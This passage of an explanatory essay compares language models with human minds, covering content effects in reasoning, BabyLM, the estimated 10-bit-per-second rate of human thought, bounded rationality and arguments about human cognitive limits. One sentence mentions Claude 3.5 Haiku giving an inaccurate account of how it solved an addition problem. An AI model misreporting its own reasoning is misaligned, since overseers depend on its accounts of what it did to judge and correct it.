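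Content effects do not require a mind with a separate logical faculty that intuition sometimes overrules, since language models show them without any such built-in division. The models could have acquired them in at least two ways. They may have learned from descriptions of the world in text that believable conclusions are usually true, and people could acquire the habit from experience in the same way. Or they may imitate the reasoning in their training text, much of which came from people with the same bias. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) notes that the mechanism in the models remains poorly understood, although later experiments have also found content effects with other forms of argument.

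A model and a person can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), which Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, Loru and colleagues tested how models judge the reliability of news sources. They used 7,715 English-language news sites, half of which the ratings company NewsGuard had labelled reliable and half unreliable. They examined both the models' verdicts and their justifications, and had volunteers follow the same procedure. The verdicts often agreed, but the criteria differed systematically.

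This is good evidence that the two groups present their judgements differently. It is weaker evidence about how they reach them, because stated reasons are also behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the one in an addition problem when it hadn't, and people are often wrong about their own reasons.

The experiment in *Label Over Logic?* (May 2026) gets around this by changing one cue. People and three language models, including GPT-5.2, rated the logic of comments on news headlines, using the same questions and scales. Some comments carried a label saying that a person, an AI or both had written them. The labels swayed people more than they swayed the models. The models rated each comment separately with no memory of the others, which may account for some of the difference. Still, a model could match people's average rating while depending much less on the labels. Such a model would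 be less biased than people, so a researcher who used it to study human prejudice would underestimate that prejudice.

### The words a child hears

Identical answers can also hide a difference in how much experience each learner needed. Recordings in American homes suggest that a young child hears about 12,300 words a day from adults. At that rate, she will have heard about 45 million by the age of ten. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 250,000 times what the child hears in those ten years.

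Chen and colleagues are right that a slow learner can end up just as able. But the gap matters a lot for understanding how people learn, because Llama's training doesn't reproduce whatever lets a ten-year-old speak English after 45 million words.

The BabyLM Challenge, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues launched in 2023, tests how well a language model can learn from about as many words as a child hears. Competitors may train a model on no more than 100 million words, which a child might hear by her early teens, or on 10 million in a harder version. The text includes transcribed speech to children, children's books and film subtitles. In the first year, the winning design outscored models trained on trillions of words in the organisers' tests of grammar and understanding. Many teams imitated childhood by starting the training with simple sentences, but this mostly helped little. In 2024,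 entries that used more computing power tended to do better, and no entry that learned from both pictures and words beat the organisers' baseline models.

The winning models were less like children than the word count suggests, because a model can go over the same text many times, while a child hears most sentences once. A child also sees what people are talking about, asks for things, and finds out whether she has been understood.

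Noam Chomsky and many other linguists have argued that children hear too little to work out the grammar of their language, so they must be born with some knowledge of what grammars are like. The BabyLM results count against the simplest version of this argument. A network with no built-in grammar learned much of English from about as many words as a child hears, so a lot of the necessary evidence must be in the words. This doesn't show that children learn the same way. Llama was trained on far more text than a child hears, but that doesn't show that grammar is innate either. Children could need fewer words because they also learn from what they see and do, or because they are born with a talent for learning that isn't specific to language.

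A more direct test is to see which languages a network has difficulty learning. Chomsky claimed that language models learn impossible languages, ones that no human community could speak, as easily as real ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested this by altering the BabyLM text according to unnatural rules, such as marking a verb by a symbol placed exactly four words later. A small model, GPT-2, learned ordinary English more easily than the altered versions. Imry Ziv and colleagues (2025) tried more languages and more kinds of alteration, and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned the real and altered versions equally easily. If that wider result holds, children have a preference for certain kinds of language that the network lacks, and its success with English is weak evidence of how they learn it. The comparison with children is partly guesswork, since nobody can raise a child on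 an impossible language.

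## Whether a match would expose the limits of the human mind

A machine that matched people might tell psychologists little about how people think and still tell them something about how much human thinking amounts to. If a small van makes every delivery that a firm's lorry used to make, nobody learns how the lorry's engine works, but they do learn that the deliveries never needed a lorry. The inference about human limits is of this kind:

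1. A machine does everything that a typical mind does.
2. The machine is a finite mechanism, and engineers know what it consists of.
3. So nothing that a typical mind does requires more than a finite mechanism of that kind.
4. The mechanism has limits, and engineers can easily extend it, for example by adding memory or running it faster.
5. So typical human thinking is limited, and far from the best thinking possible.

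Step 3 follows from the first two steps and requires only an ability match. Step 5 is less secure, because "limited" can mean at least four things. A mind can have a small capacity, such as a memory that holds only a few items. It can rank low among possible minds. It can lack any special ingredient, so that it does nothing a machine couldn't do. Or it can be unable to grasp some truths however long it tries, which the philosopher Colin McGinn calls cognitive closure. A mind can have one of these limits without the others. A vast computer would have an enormous capacity but no special ingredient, and a mind with an immaterial soul might still have a poor memory.

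### No special ingredient

The argument is strongest with this meaning. If a machine did everything a typical mind does, then nothing typical minds do would need a soul, or the non-computable physics that Penrose proposed. The argument from physics already concludes that a computer could in principle do what a person does, but people dispute its premises. An actual machine would settle the matter without them. People might still have something extra, such as consciousness, but it wouldn't be necessary for anything the tests covered.

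Chen and colleagues end their commentary with a comparison that fits this meaning well. In the passage that Daily Nous quotes, they write that Copernicus displaced humans from the centre of the cosmos and Darwin from a privileged place in nature. Turing then suggested that humans "might not embody the only way to be intelligent". (Sigmund Freud had made a similar list in 1917, with his own psychoanalysis in third place.)

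A matching machine would show that human intelligence isn't the only kind, but would leave open how good it is. Copernicus showed that the Earth is one planet among several, without showing that it is small or bad. Darwin showed that people have the same kind of origin as other animals, but people are still better at algebra. The comparison with the planets is weaker in one respect, because language models learned from what people wrote, while the other planets didn't come from the Earth.

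If people do have a special ingredient and used it to write books and solve problems, a machine that learned from the results might reproduce them without having the ingredient, as a printing press reproduces a sonnet. The mechanism in step 2 would then include trillions of words written by the minds it is supposed to match. To answer this objection, the machine has to succeed at tasks whose solutions weren't in its training data. Astra's success at unfamiliar games is some evidence that machines can do this, as is the success of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that became better than any person at Go by playing only against itself. But both results cover far less than the whole of human thought.

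The tests may also leave out the abilities people consider special. The essay *Humanitas ex machina* argues that "human-level intelligence" usually means what someone can do at a computer, which omits reading a face, sensing the give and take of a conversation, and the obscure processes behind dreams and intuitions. Even Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties do not list creativity separately. *Humanitas ex machina* also mentions a 2022 paper that proposed 328 benchmarks just to assess AI's effect on occupations.

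This is a good reason to restrict step 3 to abilities somebody has tested, but a weaker reason to believe in a special ingredient. If intuition lets the clerk at the builders' merchant do something, such as notice that a regular customer is about to leave for a competitor, testers can check whether a machine can do it too. The argument isn't about intuition that makes no difference to anything she does.

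### Ten bits a second

Psychologists measured limits of the human mind long before machines could hold a conversation. In 1956 George Miller estimated that people can hold about seven items in mind, plus or minus two, a figure that *Artificial Stupidity* still uses. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the true figure is about four once experimenters stop people from rehearsing or grouping the items. Someone who recognises 1-0-6-6 as the date of a battle can store the four digits as one item, so her memory seems larger than it is. *Artificial Stupidity* also describes the psychological refractory period, a delay in responding to a second task when people are still dealing with the first.

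Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, tried to put a single number on human thinking and arrived at about 10 bits a second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They count only differences that matter to the task, so it makes no difference how hard a typist hits a key. An expert typist copies 120 words a minute, or two a second. A word has about five characters, and an English character carries only about one bit, because the letters before it usually make it easy to guess:

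2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second

Slow fingers don't explain this low rate. In one sport, contestants memorize a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorizing one means absorbing 65 bits. One record holder memorized the cube in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second, although he hardly had to move.

| Activity | Bits a second |
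|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the right key when a lamp lights up | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The figures vary by a factor of ten, so "10 bits" is only a rough estimate. Several come from champions, and the average human is presumably slower. *Vision* (2025) cites an estimate from the 1950s that people recognise about 40 bits of visual information a second. But these differences are tiny compared with the gap Zheng and Meister want to explain. They estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second, 100 million times what people use. A single nerve cell in the cortex can transmit about as many bits a second as the whole person does.

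At 10 bits a second, someone who learned day and night for a hundred years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" estimates that specifying all the connections in that person's brain would take about 50 terabytes, more than ten thousand times as much. The paper also can't explain why people think about only one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another, although comparing them all at once would be a great advantage. Markus Meister, who co-wrote the paper, told the New York Times that the 10-bit figure is "a bit of a counterweight" to hyperbole about the brain's power (Zimmer 2024). The neuroscientist Anthony Zador went further in Scientific American, saying that nature seems to have built a speed limit into conscious thought.

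The estimate of the brain's information rate depends on what it counts. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei calls the study's findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but thinks that unconscious ones, such as walking, could give much higher rates (*Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information*, Case Western Reserve University, 2025). Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, uses the Rubik's cube to explain why. Each turn requires the solver to place her fingers, steady her grip and correct the movement by touch, but the measure counts only which turn she chose. Similarly, "The usual, please" carries very few bits but can specify an order of forty items if the clerk knows the customer. Jiang concludes that the figure measures the slowest and most compressed part of a system that includes the body and its surroundings, but leaves open whether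 the brain also contains a faster stream of thoughts that never reaches behaviour.

A low rate also doesn't mean poor thinking. A photocopier that copies a 3,000-character page every second handles 3,000 bits a second by the formula used for the typist, even though it doesn't think.

All of these estimates come from studying people, and it isn't obvious what a machine that matched them would add. If it worked at a human pace only because its designers had slowed it down, its pace would not be evidence about people. Zheng and Meister mention that programs in tournaments of the video game StarCraft have to play at a rate humans can sustain.

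The size of the machine would be more informative. Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, about a sixtieth of the 50 terabytes for the brain's connections. Llama doesn't match any person on all tasks, but if a machine of that size did, then what people do wouldn't require 50 terabytes. This would put an upper limit on the storage those tasks need. It wouldn't show how much the brain can hold, because the brain might have capacity that the tasks don't use.

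### People on autopilot

The difference between what minds do and what they can do matters for one argument for the inference. In 2019 Sarah Constantin, a mathematician and blogger, read samples from GPT-2, a weak predecessor of today's language models. They looked normal when she skimmed them, but when she concentrated she found them full of nonsense. Her conclusion became the title of her essay, *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*. She thought that much ordinary reading and talking involves little more than noticing which words usually go together, so GPT-2 could pass for a person as long as the reader wasn't concentrating.

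In *Why I Believe We Have Already Achieved Artificial General Intelligence, Even Superintelligence*, Hargadon (2026) makes the bolder claim that human intelligence evolved mainly for managing relationships through talk. He thinks people are poor at finding the truth unless institutions such as peer review and courts force them to face contrary evidence. In his view, language models resemble the storytelling part of the mind and need the same correction. His argument that the models are already superintelligent isn't very persuasive, because he defines intelligence as the skill at which they excel.

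The small talk in the five-minute Turing tests supports Constantin's more modest point, but her title applies only to people who are not concentrating. A clerk who absent-mindedly agrees that the weather is dreadful can, ten minutes later, work out why the stock count is wrong. A machine that matched the clerk on a typical morning would show how little thought that morning required. To learn about the limits of the clerk's mind, researchers would have to compare the two when the clerk was trying hard.

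### Making good use of a small mind

Even a person who is trying hard seldom finds the best answer. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people lack the time and computing power to compare every option, so they look for one that is good enough. Economists and psychologists call this bounded rationality. An error can therefore result from a sensible way of saving effort.

Suppose the clerk has to buy a case of hinges. Suppliers' prices are spread evenly between £100 and £200, and each phone call to ask for a price uses £5 of her time. If she decides in advance to make *n* calls and buys from the cheapest supplier, the firm can expect to spend

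100 + 100/(n + 1) + 5n

pounds in total. One call gives £155, three or four calls give £140, and ten give £159. She should stop after three or four, although a cheaper supplier very probably exists. An observer who knew all the prices would say that she had chosen badly. A machine that could get each price for 5p should ask 44 suppliers, and would spend about £104.

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) builds a general account of the human mind on this idea. In this account, people choose which thoughts to have as well as what to do, and weigh the value of a better decision against the effort of reaching it. Griffiths thinks this explains why psychologists find people disappointingly irrational while computer scientists admire how much people do with so little.

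Griffiths traces much of human intelligence to three limits. People live for less than a million hours, so they must learn from few examples. Each person has one brain with fixed computing power, so they break problems into parts. And people can't copy the contents of one brain into another, so they need language and teaching. Machines face none of these limits in the same form, because engineers can give them more data, add processors, and copy what one machine has learned into another.

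Human methods for solving the Rubik's cube, for example, take more moves than the best computer solutions but are much easier to learn. Computers have found a way to solve the cube from any position in at most 20 moves, but the solutions form a gigantic table with little pattern. The fastest people need about 50 moves. Their methods have intermediate goals, such as finishing one side first, and fit in a short booklet.

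If Griffiths is right, a machine without human limits has no reason to think as people do, and a behavioural match could be only imitation. Imposing the limits one at a time would reveal more. Engineers could train several copies of a machine without human examples, give some much less memory, and see whether only those began to set intermediate goals. If so, that would be evidence that limited computing power produces the habit in people too. Psychologists could run this experiment without waiting for a machine that matches a human.

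### Where people rank

*We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (Newman, 2025) compares people with what physics allows. A cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. Multiplying one pair takes a few million very simple steps, which would take a person weeks. The phone does it with about as much energy as 0.00003 grams of fat contains. Multiplication isn't inherently difficult, so people must be extremely bad at it.

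People are less bad at chess. IBM's Deep Blue needed 480 custom chips to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and it won by only two games to one, with three draws. A program on a laptop would now beat any human player easily, but it can't play a lifetime's worth of chess in a second. Newman infers that the brain is reasonably well suited to judging positions and badly suited to exploring thousands of lines of play. He thinks that when machines overtake people, they usually do the task in a different way.

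Newman sees no reason to think people are the best possible at anything. Evolution didn't select for scientific research, and the achievements of someone like Einstein suggest that there is room for improvement. He admits that human ability could be close to a ceiling in some fields. Perhaps no mind can do science much faster than experiments allow. But he knows of no evidence that people have reached such a ceiling.

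His examples show where the argument from a match is weakest. Multiplication and chess reveal human limits because machines far surpassed people at them. If a machine only matched people, human thinking could still be as good as thinking gets. The argument therefore depends on step 4, the claim that engineers can easily extend the machine. Engineers can easily add memory and speed, but a machine that runs ten times as fast may just reach the same wrong answer sooner.

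Machines trained on human output might also stop near the human level because their training examples do. In that case, a match wouldn't show that human ability is near a natural maximum. But models can sometimes outperform the people they learn from. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a chess model on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at about 1,500.

Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the rest spread their choices evenly over six bad ones, 10% each. A player chosen at random is right 40% of the time, while a model that always plays the most popular move is right every time. Playing the most popular move fails when most players make the same mistake, which is a reason to expect models to inherit people's shared prejudices more readily than their individual mistakes.

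The argument also concerns only the typical mind. Human ability varies a great deal, so a machine that matched the median adult would show nothing about the limits of the best mathematicians or of people working together. Griffiths illustrates the second point with a method from statistics called a particle filter. Imagine 1,000 people, half of whom believe theory A and half theory B. Then something happens that is three times as likely if A is true. If the next generation prefers teachers in proportion to how well their theories predicted the event, 750 people will believe A. After a second such event, 900 will. A perfect calculation of the probabilities would give the same proportions, although nobody did the calculation and each person held only one belief at a time.

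This makes the comparison between one person and a language model rather lopsided. If the model knows more law than the clerk, that is partly because it has learned from the accumulated work of a civilisation, while she has had only one lifetime to learn.

### What people are still good at

Gary Marcus, who wrote the book *Kluge* about the mind's flaws, accepts that the human mind falls far short of the best possible but denies that AI has matched it. The flaws he lists are shaky memory, weak self-control, limited computing power, and biases such as looking for evidence that confirms what one already believes. He thinks better minds are possible and might exist one day. But he also says people were much better than the AI he was writing about at several things, including making sense of a scene, finding their way around the physical world and adapting their thinking. He concludes that neither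 people nor AI are more intelligent, because intelligence has many dimensions.

His position is consistent, and it shows that the case for human limits doesn't depend on a match. Psychologists found the biases by testing people against logic and statistics, and they can also test memory, such as whether someone remembers a phone number, without comparing people to a machine.

Machines' failures could be evidence of human strengths. If engineers have spent decades and billions of pounds trying to get a robot to fasten a button, fastening buttons is probably a hard problem that people solve very well. Newman suggests that the skills best suited to the human brain will be the last that AI acquires. This is at best a rough guide, because the order also depends on what is easy to measure and what companies want to sell.

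Evidence for human strengths found this way can also disappear quickly as AI improves, even though people are no worse at the task than before. In February 2025 Newman gave ARC-AGI-1, an early set of ARC puzzles, as an example of a test on which AI was well short of superhuman. OpenAI's o3 scored 92% on the public puzzles at about $2,900 each, and Newman thought he could beat it because he usually saw the main idea within ten seconds. In 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents a puzzle.

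### Truths nobody could grasp

McGinn's cognitive closure is a much stronger kind of limit than a small memory. In a 1989 paper he argued that a mind is closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that thing. Monkeys can't form the concept of an electron, and no amount of training will change this. McGinn thought that people are in the same position with whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that monkeys can't understand questions about electrons either, whereas people understand the question McGinn thinks they can't answer.

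A match couldn't show who is right. A machine with exactly the abilities of a typical person would be stuck wherever a typical person is stuck, and neither could tell the other what they were missing. A machine that went far beyond people might provide evidence. If it produced a theory of consciousness that made excellent predictions, and the best scientists still couldn't follow it after years of teaching, McGinn's view would look more plausible, although the theory might just be too long to learn in a human lifetime. Difficulty alone wouldn't be enough to support his view. Nobody can memorize the table of shortest solutions to the Rubik's cube, but anyone can check an entry, and there may be no deeper reason behind it to grasp.

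Hassabis claims that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time and memory, and people can extend their memories with pencil and paper. This seems to imply that few, if any, problems are closed to human understanding. But a person might follow every line of a machine's theory without understanding the whole, as Searle follows the rules in the Chinese Room without understanding Chinese.

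The human mind may be one of the things people can't fully understand. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) asks whether people could fully understand the input and output of human thinking. It uses a standard from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, which would require people to program an accurate simulation of the mind and understand its algorithms. The paper applies its proposed limit to any finite group of people, and to their understanding of an AI that accurately simulates them.

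Whether or not the paper's argument works, training could produce a match that fails Knuth's standard, since researchers can so far explain only small parts of what a trained network does. People would then have built something that thinks as well as they do without understanding either it or their own minds. But complete understanding is a demanding standard. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, yet groups of engineers can explain why it flies.

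### If machines skip the average

Because AI's abilities are uneven, the first machine to match the median adult in everything will probably be far better at most things. The argument about a special ingredient would still hold, because the machine would do everything a typical mind does. The argument about rank would become stronger, because the better machine would already exist and nobody would have to guess whether engineers could build it.

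Psychologists would lose something, though. A machine that never forgot a supplier's name would be no help in finding out why the clerk does.

Machines might also far surpass people in most abilities but remain worse in one or two. Ranking one mind above the other would then require deciding how much each ability matters. Eikelboom (2021) describes human intelligence as one of many possible forms of general intelligence, which fits that outcome better than a single scale on which people rank low.

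Any ranking also depends on whether the competitors have the same resources. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and learns from one lifetime. If a data centre outperformed it using millions of times the power, we would know that better minds are possible, but not whether one could run on 20 watts. Griffiths's account is consistent with people using their limited resources quite efficiently. To show that they don't, engineers would have to build a machine that learned the clerk's job with only as much experience and energy as she used, and then did it better than she does.
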